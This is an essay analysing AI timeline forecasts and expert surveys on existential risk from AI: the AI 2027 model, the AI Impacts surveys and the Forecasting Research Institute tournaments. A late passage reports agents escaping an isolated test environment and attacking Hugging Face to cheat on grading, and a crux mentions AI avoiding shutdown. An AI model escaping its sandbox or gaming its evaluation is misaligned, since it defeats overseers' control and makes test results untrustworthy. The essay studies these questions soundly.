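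Cotra wrote that she had spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. Her estimate of its speed came mostly from a study of six image-recognition programs, which measured how much less computation newer programs needed to match one from 2012. She then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise for something nobody has built. Later research found that progress is much faster on hard tasks at the frontier than on old, easy ones.

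Critics of biological anchors had mostly attacked the comparison with the brain, which remains untested because no one knows how much computation a transformative AI will need. The mistake was in a different input, and researchers found it because they could measure that input. Cotra had published each input separately, so someone could replace the bad one and keep the rest.

### The AI 2027 model

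In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project (2025) described month by month how AI might automate its own development and become superintelligent by the end of 2027. When they published it, they considered 2027 the most likely single year, but their median estimates were later. Many readers nonetheless took the title as their forecast. In *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

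One of the models behind the scenario used time horizons measured by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the length of software tasks it can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take a skilled person. This horizon had been doubling every few months, and the forecasters extended the trend until it was long enough for an AI to replace the best human programmers.

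The forecasters had to choose the shape of the curve. If every doubling of the horizon takes the same time, growth is exponential. They also gave substantial weight to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, because an AI that can handle a year-long project may need few new skills for a two-year one. But such a curve reaches an infinite horizon on a fixed date. If the first doubling takes six months, all the later ones together take another four and a half years.

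titotal published a long critique in 2025, arguing that this assumption mattered more than the data. On the accelerating curve, even an enormous change in the current abilities of AI barely moved the forecast. A simplified calculation shows why. It starts with a six-month doubling time and asks when an AI will be able to complete tasks that take a person 1,000 hours.

| Horizon today | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
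|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 5.0 years | 3.3 years |
| 1 minute | 7.9 years | 4.1 years |
| 1 second | 10.9 years | 4.5 years |

On the accelerating curve, assuming that today's AI can manage only one-second tasks instead of hour-long ones, a 3,600-fold difference, delays the predicted date by little more than a year. A forecaster using that curve could be badly wrong about today's AI and still get nearly the same date, so METR's measurements provide little of the support they appear to. titotal also found that a curve in the forecasters' published graph hadn't come from their model.

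The AI Futures Project acknowledged the error in the graph and released a new model in December 2025. *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, a commentary by the Japanese technology editor 一色 (Isshiki), gives the model's representative dates as May 2031 for an automated coder and July 2034 for superintelligence. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Isshiki had thought the original scenario close to fortune-telling and recommended reading the new dates as a thought experiment.

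Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an automated coder soon moved back from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceded in August that relying on time horizons had "huge weaknesses". They wrote that nobody knows which horizon would amount to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would. They also accepted titotal's main point, that disagreement over the shape of the curve can produce vastly different predictions. They added two other methods, based on how much AI speeds up programmers and on AI companies' revenue.

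### The November 2026 forecasts

Less than three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) made a much larger change in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. That milestone is roughly when a company would choose AI researchers alone over the best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

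Their main evidence was an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, explains that METR combined the results of many tests into one score for Anthropic's models. Since October 2025 that score had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the test questions were, its estimate of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration and called this highly uncertain. It also concluded that faster growth in computing power couldn't explain the change, but the public version leaves out the evidence for this conclusion.

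Lifland and his co-authors used these figures to estimate a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI, adding about 80% of the additional 0.9 to the original pace. If the score had risen only 1.1 times as fast as before, the same calculation would have given less than 1.1. So the forecast depends heavily on one organisation's central estimate for one company and on a guess about the cause of the acceleration.

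The result was also unlikely under the forecasters' own model. In August, even Kokotajlo's version, the most aggressive, had given less than a 4% chance to an acceleration of 1.7 or more by November. The forecasters then kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, which produced a median date of February 2027 for a superhuman AI researcher. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. Selecting the matching runs is a standard way to use new evidence, but here it means relying on rare runs of a model whose forecast had just been badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues investigated why it had failed and reached no strong conclusions.

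Other forecasters read the same evidence more cautiously. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, and thought that people who changed their minds so sharply should have reacted to earlier signs. Slow forecasts have also failed recently. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) found that progress had outpaced his own March 2025 extrapolations of existing trends.

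In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their AI 2027 scenario with events and calculated in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By July they had raised this to about 75%. The best score on a test of fixing software bugs in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn curve.

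The 65% also depends on the averaging method. It is an average over categories, whereas the mean over individual predictions is 75% and the median is 84%. The newsletter Second Thoughts pointed out that AI's contribution to the speed of research, which drives the scenario, had reached only 17% of the predicted level, so the overall figure came mostly from other measures, such as test scores and data centres. By November the authors estimated that this contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. Either AI's effect on research grew extraordinarily fast in 2026, or at least one of the two estimates was far off.

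### From arrival to catastrophe

AI arriving as soon as these forecasters expect would settle only the beginning of Carlsmith's chain. Setting both the feasibility of APS systems and the incentives to build them to 100% raises his 5% to just under 10%. The remaining uncertainty is mostly about whether safe systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones, whether the dangerous ones cause enormous damage, and whether people fail to stop them. The risk is below 1% if each of these has a 20% chance, and almost 50% if each has an 80% chance. An early arrival would probably make these steps more likely, because researchers would have less time to prepare, but no arrival model estimates by how much.

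Researchers can test some of the conditions behind these steps. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matches Carlsmith's premises with narrower claims, including that some AI systems will know that they are AI systems and whether they are in training or in use. Researchers can look for this knowledge in existing models, and a clear result should change the estimated probability that dangerous systems will pass their safety tests. They can't run a comparable experiment on whether humanity would recover after a trillion-dollar AI disaster, so Carlsmith and his reviewers had to rely on their own judgment for that step.

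## Asking experts and forecasters

When nobody can measure how likely a step is, researchers can at least collect several people's judgments. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get probability estimates from people with relevant knowledge. The organisers must decide whom to ask, how to word the questions, whether participants may confer, how to reward forecasts that nobody can check for decades, and how to combine the answers.

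The result can depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the audience at a public event at Harvard gave a median probability of about 50% that AI will cause human extinction or a comparable loss of human power. In 2023, AI researchers gave a median of 5% when asked nearly the same question. The audience had chosen to attend, which may help explain the gap. A small change in the wording and two more years of AI progress may also have contributed.

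Palisade Research, a non-profit, interviewed people who work or have worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the chance of extinction at about one half, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that it found people through its own contacts and that members of safety teams are over-represented, so the interviews can't show how many insiders agree, though they are a good source for insiders' reasons.

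### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, invites every researcher it can reach who recently published in leading AI venues, rather than hand-picking participants. Katja Grace has led four of these surveys since 2016. AI Impacts collected answers for the latest one in December 2024 but didn't publish it until September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the group invited 19,874 people who had published in 2023 at five conferences or in one journal. It received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580, after removing people it had invited by mistake.

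The main question was what probability respondents put on future AI advances causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of ...". Some respondents, chosen at random, got a version about human inability to control advanced AI, and others got one limited to the next 100 years.

| | October 2023 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invited | About 20,000 | 19,874 |
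| Response rate | 15% | 10% |
| Responses analysed | 2,778 | 1,580 |
| Median answer to the main question | 5% | 10% |
| Mean answer to the main question | 16.2% | 18.3% |

The median doubled in just over a year, but the mean hardly rose. Many answers cluster at 5% and 10% because people like round numbers, so a small shift in opinion can move the median from one to the other. Across all three versions of the question in 2024, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had switched to an answer below 10%, the combined median would have dropped below 10% too.

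The spread of the estimates matters more than the median. A quarter of respondents gave 1% or less, and another quarter gave 25% or more. Hanania concludes in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* that people outside the field can't defer to its experts, because the experts don't agree on anything.

### Who answered and who didn't

Nine out of ten people invited in 2024 didn't reply. The same problem came up after the 2023 survey, in the discussion under Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024). One commenter suspected that researchers who don't worry about AI had ignored the invitation, and noted that some leading medical journals want response rates above 60%. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied by asking how large the bias would have to be. Here is his calculation applied to the 51% from 2024:

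| How likely researchers who give at least 10% are to respond, compared with the rest | Implied share of all invited researchers who would give at least 10% |
|---|---|
| Half as likely | 68% |
| Equally likely | 51% |
| 1.5 times as likely | 41% |
| Twice as likely | 34% |
| Three times as likely | 26% |

In principle, the true share could be as low as 5%, if nobody who didn't respond would have given 10% or more. Christiano thought even a twofold difference would be surprising, because the largest differences between groups such as academics and industry researchers were about 1.5-fold. So non-response could change the reported share, but it probably doesn't explain the concern that respondents expressed.

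Grace, in *FAQ* (2025), offers more direct evidence from the 2023 survey. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few people quit when they saw the word "extinction". Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impact of smarter-than-human machines had the same median as everyone else, 5%. They are unlikely to have filled in the survey to publicise a danger they had barely thought about.

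That last result is good evidence against bias, but it also raises doubts about the respondents' expertise. If researchers who have never considered the question give the same median as the whole group, the survey may be recording first reactions. Christiano considered this a much larger complication than non-response. He thought typical machine-learning researchers hadn't thought seriously about AI's effects but found a range of bad outcomes intuitively plausible. Grace adds that those who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or somewhat higher probabilities. Thinking about the subject therefore doesn't seem to remove the worry, though people who are already worried have more reason to think about it.

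Selection effects can bias survey estimates in either direction. In 2023, researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond, and those who did gave higher probabilities of disaster than other respondents, which lowered the overall estimates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns that surveys may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since anyone who expects little from AI has less reason to make a career of it. This could raise the estimates, because researchers who expect powerful AI soon may also see more danger in it. But people who consider AI too dangerous to build may leave the field or never join it, and surveys of published researchers would then miss their higher estimates.

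Employees of the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the six venues. Nobody knows whether including more of them would raise or lower the median. Offering more money did not fix the low response rate, which if anything fell when Grace offered $100, twice the usual amount.

### Wording and answer format

AI Impacts asks some researchers when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and asks others the same about every occupation. Occupations consist of tasks, so the dates should be close. In the 2024 survey, the forecast reached 50% in 2042 for tasks and in 2098 for occupations. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), found an even larger gap in 2023 and couldn't explain it. They also found that people who gave a probability for each of several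 fixed years put a 50% chance of machines doing every task 34 years away, while people who gave a year for each of several fixed probabilities put it 17 years away.

Answers about extinction vary less with the wording, but in 2023 the median was 10% when the question was about losing control of AI and 5% when it was about AI advances in general. This is odd because losing control is only one way AI advances could cause a disaster, so a disaster caused that way can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Different people answered the two versions, so no individual contradicted themselves, and the preference for round numbers may explain the gap. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into the difference between 5% and 10%.

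Grace concedes that nobody knows how many respondents had literal extinction in mind. Some respondents mentioned other terrible outcomes in their written comments. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* recounts that headlines in January 2024 nevertheless reported a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity.

It's also unclear how seriously people meant their numbers. Zvi, in *AI Impacts Survey*, finds it contradictory to give a 10% chance of extinction without feeling extreme concern. In the 2024 survey, 51% of respondents put the chance of extinction or disempowerment at 10% or more, but only 46% thought powerful AI with badly set goals deserved at least substantial concern, compared with 83% for the spread of false information. The questions about concern covered only the next thirty years, which may explain some of the difference. People may also often use a number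 like 5% to mean "a small chance, I don't know", as a commenter on the 2023 results suspected.

An experiment with the public suggests that how a question is asked can greatly change the probabilities people give. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, and his colleagues described it in their 2023 report on a forecasting tournament. They showed some people examples of rare events, such as a 1 in 300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked them to give the probability of extinction as "1 in X". Their answers were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those of people who gave percentages. A drop of six orders of magnitude would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

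The researchers changed both the examples and the format, so the experiment can't show which mattered. In the discussion under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, commenters proposed testing them separately by pairing percentages with rare events and odds with common ones, such as rolling a five with a die. An employee of the institute expected a weaker effect among experts, who already have opinions about AI risk, and among superforecasters, who are used to working with probabilities. The critic who had raised the issue replied that the effect could be a thousand times weaker and still transform the estimates.

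Grace doubts that the format explains her survey's results. A researcher who believed the chance was 0.0001% and wanted to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%. Many respondents gave 10%, 25% or more, and it's hard to believe that all of them meant a tiny fraction of a percent. As far as she knows, researchers have also observed the effect only once.

These are good reasons to think that AI researchers don't secretly believe the odds are one in a million, but they don't show that percentages produce accurate answers. A percentage scale may lead people to give numbers between 1 and 99, while a list of freak accidents may lead them to give tiny ones. The experiment suggests that many members of the public have no stable estimate for a survey to measure. Karger said in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024)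 that forecasting researchers don't know how to elicit very low probabilities, so the published figures could be too high or too low.

Some experts prefer not to give a probability, and any median estimate has to leave them out. In a poll of 50 Nordic researchers and experts by the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet, three mathematics professors at Chalmers University put the chance of an AI catastrophe before 2050 at 60–80%. Others called the risk low, and a third group thought too little is known to make an estimate, according to Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*.

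### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

A respondent spends about a quarter of an hour on the AI Impacts survey. The Forecasting Research Institute wanted more considered estimates, and in 2022 it brought together 169 experts and superforecasters for the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. From June to October they forecast the risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats, along with dozens of shorter-run questions. The tournament had four stages:

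1. Participants made their forecasts alone.
2. They discussed them in teams made up only of experts or only of superforecasters, and could revise them.
3. They did the same in mixed teams.
4. They read another team's arguments and made their final revisions.

The median forecasts for 2100 were:

| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| More than 10% of humanity dies within five years, from any cause | 20% | 9% |
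| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% (AI experts) | 0.38% |
| Human extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

The gap between the two groups' estimates, in percentage points, was largest for AI. But the experts' estimate of extinction risk was about eight times the superforecasters' for AI and about seven times for nuclear war, so their disagreement wasn't unique to AI. People who worried more about AI also tended to worry more about nuclear weapons and pandemics. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from different general views of how fragile the world is.

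The experts weren't a representative sample. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, and many people in that movement consider AI risk a priority. The experts were also more likely to drop out of the tournament (51%, compared with 19% of the superforecasters). One commenter suggested that a long tournament about the end of the world attracts experts who are unusually open to strange ideas, which would raise their estimates.

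The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolve within about two years, and few had studied AI. They may rely too much on the assumption that things will go on as before, which usually works over two years but could fail over eighty. Another commenter noted that Samotsvety and Metaculus forecasters, who have excellent records, give higher estimates of AI risk than the average superforecaster. These are only a few examples, but they suggest that a good forecasting record doesn't necessarily lead to an estimate as low as 0.38%.

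### Paying for answers nobody can check

Forecasters in a tournament usually earn prizes for being right, but forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to award them. The institute experimented with reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other participants' forecasts. Suppose a forecaster predicts that the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI will be 4% among AI experts and 0.5% among superforecasters. The actual medians are 3% and 0.38%, so she scores well, whatever happens by 2100. To earn a bonus, participants also had to write explanations that others found persuasive.

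The method rewards forecasters for predicting a group's conclusion, so it relies on them expecting the group to examine the evidence carefully. A forecaster who expects this can best predict the conclusion by examining the evidence carefully herself. But a forecaster can also score well by guessing the group's prejudices, in which case her score doesn't reflect how well she judged the risk from AI.

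Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the participants who best predicted others' forecasts gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. They also found that strong proponents of AI risk overestimated how worried other people were. Someone who misjudges colleagues' views after months of discussion may misjudge harder matters too, so this counts somewhat against the highest estimates. But the evidence is weakened by people's tendency to assume that others think as they do, because anyone whose own opinion is close to the median can then predict the median without knowing anything about AI.

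Questions about other people's opinions are also easy to misreport. In *Introducing LEAP: The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. A commenter who checked the full report objected that this summary seemed inaccurate. The panel had predicted what share of its own members would choose the "rapid" description in 2030, so the 23% was an expected share of votes, not the probability of rapid progress.

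These three panellists would all answer 23%:

- One is certain that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of the panel to call it rapid anyway.
- One sees a 23% chance of progress so fast that the whole panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for it.
- One sees a 46% chance that half the panel calls it rapid, and otherwise expects no votes for it.

The chance that at least half the panel calls progress rapid is 0% for one of them, 23% for another and 46% for the last. The number in the announcement matches the data, so a reader would have had to check the wording of the question to find the error. Karger, one of the tournament's organisers, also confused figures in his interview with Rodriguez and Harris. He recalled the tournament's estimates of extinction from AI as 6% and 1%, which are the totals for all causes.

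### Why discussion changed so few minds

The tournament paid people to persuade one another, but few changed their minds, even among the most active. Karger and colleagues find this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence as Bayes' rule requires. They think it makes more sense if participants were looking for support for what they already believed, with little risk of embarrassment because the outcomes were so far away. As evidence, they note that the strongest proponents of AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. A more charitable explanation is that these people expect the danger to begin with much more capable systems, so their forecasts for the years before then should be ordinary.

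Some participants blamed the format. One said that feedback often took more than a week, by which time they had forgotten the details, and that their teammates were a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another wanted video calls to explore disagreements properly. The MIT and Queensland Delphi study kept its experts anonymous to limit the pressure to conform, as IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains. Organisers may have to choose between protecting people from that pressure and letting them argue at length.

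In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried a smaller, more intensive format called an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 concerned experts. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism community had recommended the concerned experts. Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, made forecasts, and debated online and by video call. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned expert spent 31.

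The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, and the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The ratio between the two medians fell from 250 to about 170. Many participants said the arguments they had heard weren't what changed their estimates.

The institute tested four explanations for the disagreement. It found moderate evidence against the explanation that the groups hadn't engaged with or understood each other, because each could summarise the other's arguments well. But a commenter noticed that the sceptics' summary of the concerned group's view left out the claim that group had put first, that avoiding extinction requires many things to go right. Lifland raised the same issue about Carlsmith's chain, and it affects which outcome a person expects by default. Karger nevertheless told Rodriguez and Harris that he saw no evidence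 that 1,000 hours of discussion would have produced agreement.

The groups may also have disagreed because they expected different things to happen by 2030. If so, a few years of events might settle the argument. Participants looked for the questions whose answers would change their estimates the most, called cruxes. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude that AI systems can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, participants expected the answer to one of the top cruxes to narrow the 22.7-point gap between typical members of the two groups by only about 1.2 points.

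The effect is so small because the sceptics thought the METR finding was very unlikely. They gave it a chance of about 1%, and said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe tenfold, from 0.1% to 1%. To be coherent, they would have to lower their estimate to about 0.09% if the finding didn't occur, since 0.01 × 1% + 0.99 × 0.09% is about 0.1%.

More generally, the sceptics said that real demonstrations of dangerous behaviour would persuade them more than theory would. SMARTmania reports that in July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, OpenAI's agents broke out of an isolated environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test was graded and cheat on it. The incident is closer to such a demonstration than anything the participants could discuss in 2023, though it doesn't satisfy the crux as they worded it.

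The institute found much stronger evidence that the two groups disagreed about the long run. Both thought AI would probably exceed human performance in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 (90% for the sceptics, 88% for the concerned). But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider set of terrible outcomes, such as a halving of the population combined with a large drop in well-being, the sceptics put the probability at 30% and the concerned group put it at 40%.

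The sceptics weren't confident that AI would turn out well, and many of them found their own estimates worryingly high. Much of the disagreement was about timing. However, the thousand-year question also counted outcomes that the question about 2100 left out, so the longer period can't explain all of the agreement.

The institute's last explanation was that the groups had different worldviews. Sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants started from the arrival of humans, which led to the extinction of large mammals on most continents. These are competing reference classes, and the groups had no shared set of cases that could show either was wrong. The concerned group also trusted theoretical arguments with several steps more than the sceptics did.

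In a discussion of the results, one commenter thought this trust came from the position the concerned group had to defend, since someone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, while a sceptic can point to the historical record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that failing to persuade people with good forecasting records should count heavily against this one. That is a fair point, but the sceptics had also failed to persuade the concerned experts. The experts may have had more at stake, since being right would make their work extraordinarily important.

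One of the most informative cruxes for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds. Changing one's view when peers do can be a sensible way to use their knowledge, but it also means that 11 people in the same community may provide much less information than 11 independent judgments would.

### Combining the answers

Suppose three forecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 0.1%, 1% and 25%. Their mean is 8.7% and their median is 1%. The geometric mean of their odds is calculated by turning each probability into odds, multiplying the three, taking the cube root and converting the result back into a probability:

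- The odds are 0.001/0.999, 0.01/0.99 and 0.25/0.75, or about 0.0010, 0.0101 and 0.3333.
- Their product is about 0.0000034, and its cube root is about 0.0150.
- Odds of 0.0150 correspond to a probability of 0.0150/1.0150, or about 1.5%.

An organiser could report 1%, 1.5% or 8.7% from the same answers. Changing one forecaster's number shows what each method responds to:

| The three estimates | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
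|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 1.5% |
| 0.1%, 1%, 50% | 17% | 1% | 2.1% |
| 0.0001%, 1%, 25% | 8.7% | 1% | 0.15% |

The mean of a group's estimates depends mostly on the most worried person, and it hardly changes if the least worried one lowers their estimate a thousandfold. The geometric mean of odds gives a very confident sceptic much more influence, and a single answer of 0% reduces the result to zero. The median resists extreme answers at both ends, but it doesn't reflect how extreme they are. A commenter on the 2023 AI Impacts survey preferred the geometric mean of odds and thought the published means and medians were probably too close to 50%. Using the geometric mean there would require deciding how to treat answers of 0%.

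No method of averaging can make up for an arbitrary choice of participants. If everyone in the adversarial collaboration had given their group's final median, the mean would have been about 10%, which neither group believed. With 18 sceptics and 4 concerned experts, the mean would have been 3.7% and the median 0.12%, and with those numbers reversed, 16.4% and 20%. The institute chose equal groups to study a disagreement, so there is no reason to think the average of their forecasts represents informed opinion.

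A large sample can make a pooled number look more certain than it is. The tournament's report gave 95% confidence intervals for the groups' medians, and the upper limit for the superforecasters' total extinction risk was only about twice the lower one. As a commenter under the announcement explained, such an interval describes uncertainty about what the median member of the group would forecast. It doesn't include the forecasters' own uncertainty, and it would have zero width if a thousand people all gave the same wrong answer.

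Averaging people's estimates improves accuracy when their mistakes differ, because some cancel out, but it can't remove a mistake they all share. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) gives an extreme example, in which 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. Their median estimate was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of estimates lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than among human researchers. Averaging five runs of each model narrowed the range somewhat. The models were also trained on much of the same text, which probably included people's published estimates of AI risk, so their 241 similar answers are much weaker evidence than 241 separate investigations would be.

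## Checking forecasters against what happened

Forecasters can all agree and still be wrong. Their past forecasts are better evidence of their accuracy, because anyone can compare those with what happened. Knight proposed the same test for a manufacturer's judgments.

### How to score a forecast

A forecaster is calibrated if the events she rates at 10% happen about 10% of the time, and likewise for every other probability she gives. A forecaster can be calibrated and still not be very useful. Suppose two forecasters predict rain over 15 days, five of which are rainy. One gives a 33% chance every day. The other gives 80% on five days, four of which are rainy, and 10% on the other ten, one of which is rainy. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only the second helps people decide when to carry an umbrella. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* calls the quality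 that the first forecaster lacks resolution, which means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't.

A scoring rule turns both qualities into one number. The two best-known rules, for a forecaster who gives an event the probability p, are:

- Brier score: (1 − p)² if the event happens, and p² if it doesn't
- Logarithmic (log) score: −ln(p) if the event happens, and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't

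Lower is better for both the Brier score and the log score, though many people leave out the minus sign in the log score, so that higher is better. The forecaster who always gave 33% averages 0.22 on the Brier score and 0.64 on the log score. The other forecaster averages 0.11 and 0.38.

Both rules are "proper", meaning that a forecaster expects her best score if she states what she really believes. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance expects a Brier score of 0.090 if she gives 10%, 0.0925 if she gives 5%, and 0.100 if she gives 20%. The rules differ most for rare events:

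| Probability given | Brier, event happens | Brier, it doesn't | Log, event happens | Log, it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 | 2.3 | 0.11 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| One in a million | 1.00 | Almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

If a rare event happens, a forecast of one in a million does much worse on the log score than a forecast of 1%, and a forecast of 0% gets an infinitely bad score. On the Brier score, all three do about equally badly. If the event doesn't happen, the one-in-a-million forecast does only slightly better than the 1% forecast on either score.

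### The tournament's first results

By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament had known answers. The results appear in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* Both superforecasters and domain experts had underestimated AI. These are the probabilities they gave to what happened:

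| Outcome | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Best AI score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Best AI score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Best AI score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Multiplying the four probabilities in each column makes this set of outcomes about 65 times as likely on the experts' forecasts as on the superforecasters'. That would be strong evidence for the experts if the four questions were independent, but all four depended on how fast language models would improve. A forecaster who misjudged that would probably miss on all four.

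Both groups underestimated progress in AI, but they overestimated it in green technology. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Superforecasters expected machines that take carbon dioxide out of the air to capture 0.32 million tonnes that year, and experts expected 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So neither group was simply pessimistic about technology. The experts' higher expectations made their forecasts more accurate than the superforecasters' on AI but less accurate on these two questions.

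Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts forecasting in their own fields were almost equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that continued the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, which may have been enough to beat the no-change algorithm but not the trend algorithm. The algorithms did well partly because many questions concerned quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that didn't happen. An algorithm that always predicts no change would also be right about catastrophes until the first one happened.

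The tournament's organisers had hoped that short-run accuracy would show whose long-run estimates to trust, but the correlations between participants' accuracy and their estimates of various long-term risks were all close to zero. With only 38 questions, luck strongly affects each person's score, which would hide a weak relationship. Most of the questions also had nothing to do with AI. The result means that neither the worried nor the unworried participants can cite their scores as support, but it doesn't show that forecasting skill is irrelevant to extinction risk.

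### AI progress in 2025 and 2026

Another group of forecasters did much better on AI. Epoch AI, a research organization, reviewed a survey in which 421 people forecast what would happen in 2025. Most of the respondents who had worked or studied in AI had five years of experience or less. Three quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people would lead to an extremely bad outcome such as extinction.

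| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competition tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
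| Americans naming computers or technology as the country's top problem | 2% | About 0.6% |

These forecasters were good at predicting test scores but worse at predicting AI's effects outside the laboratory. They also gave a 60% chance that OpenAI would raise its own risk rating for cybersecurity, 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and 65% for AI autonomy. OpenAI raised all three. The forecasts' average Brier score was 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 for answering 50% every time. Three questions are too few to judge the forecasters, but they are more closely related to catastrophic risk than mathematics test scores are.

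Members of the LEAP panel, whose forecasts of catastrophe appeared earlier, have mostly underestimated AI progress. In August 2025, Todd, a panellist, expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 and 97% in 2030. He was more optimistic than most of the panel, but AI scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. On LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, he forecast 23% for the end of 2026, which was also well above average, but AI had reached 53% by the end of 2025. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two companies had $100 billion by July.

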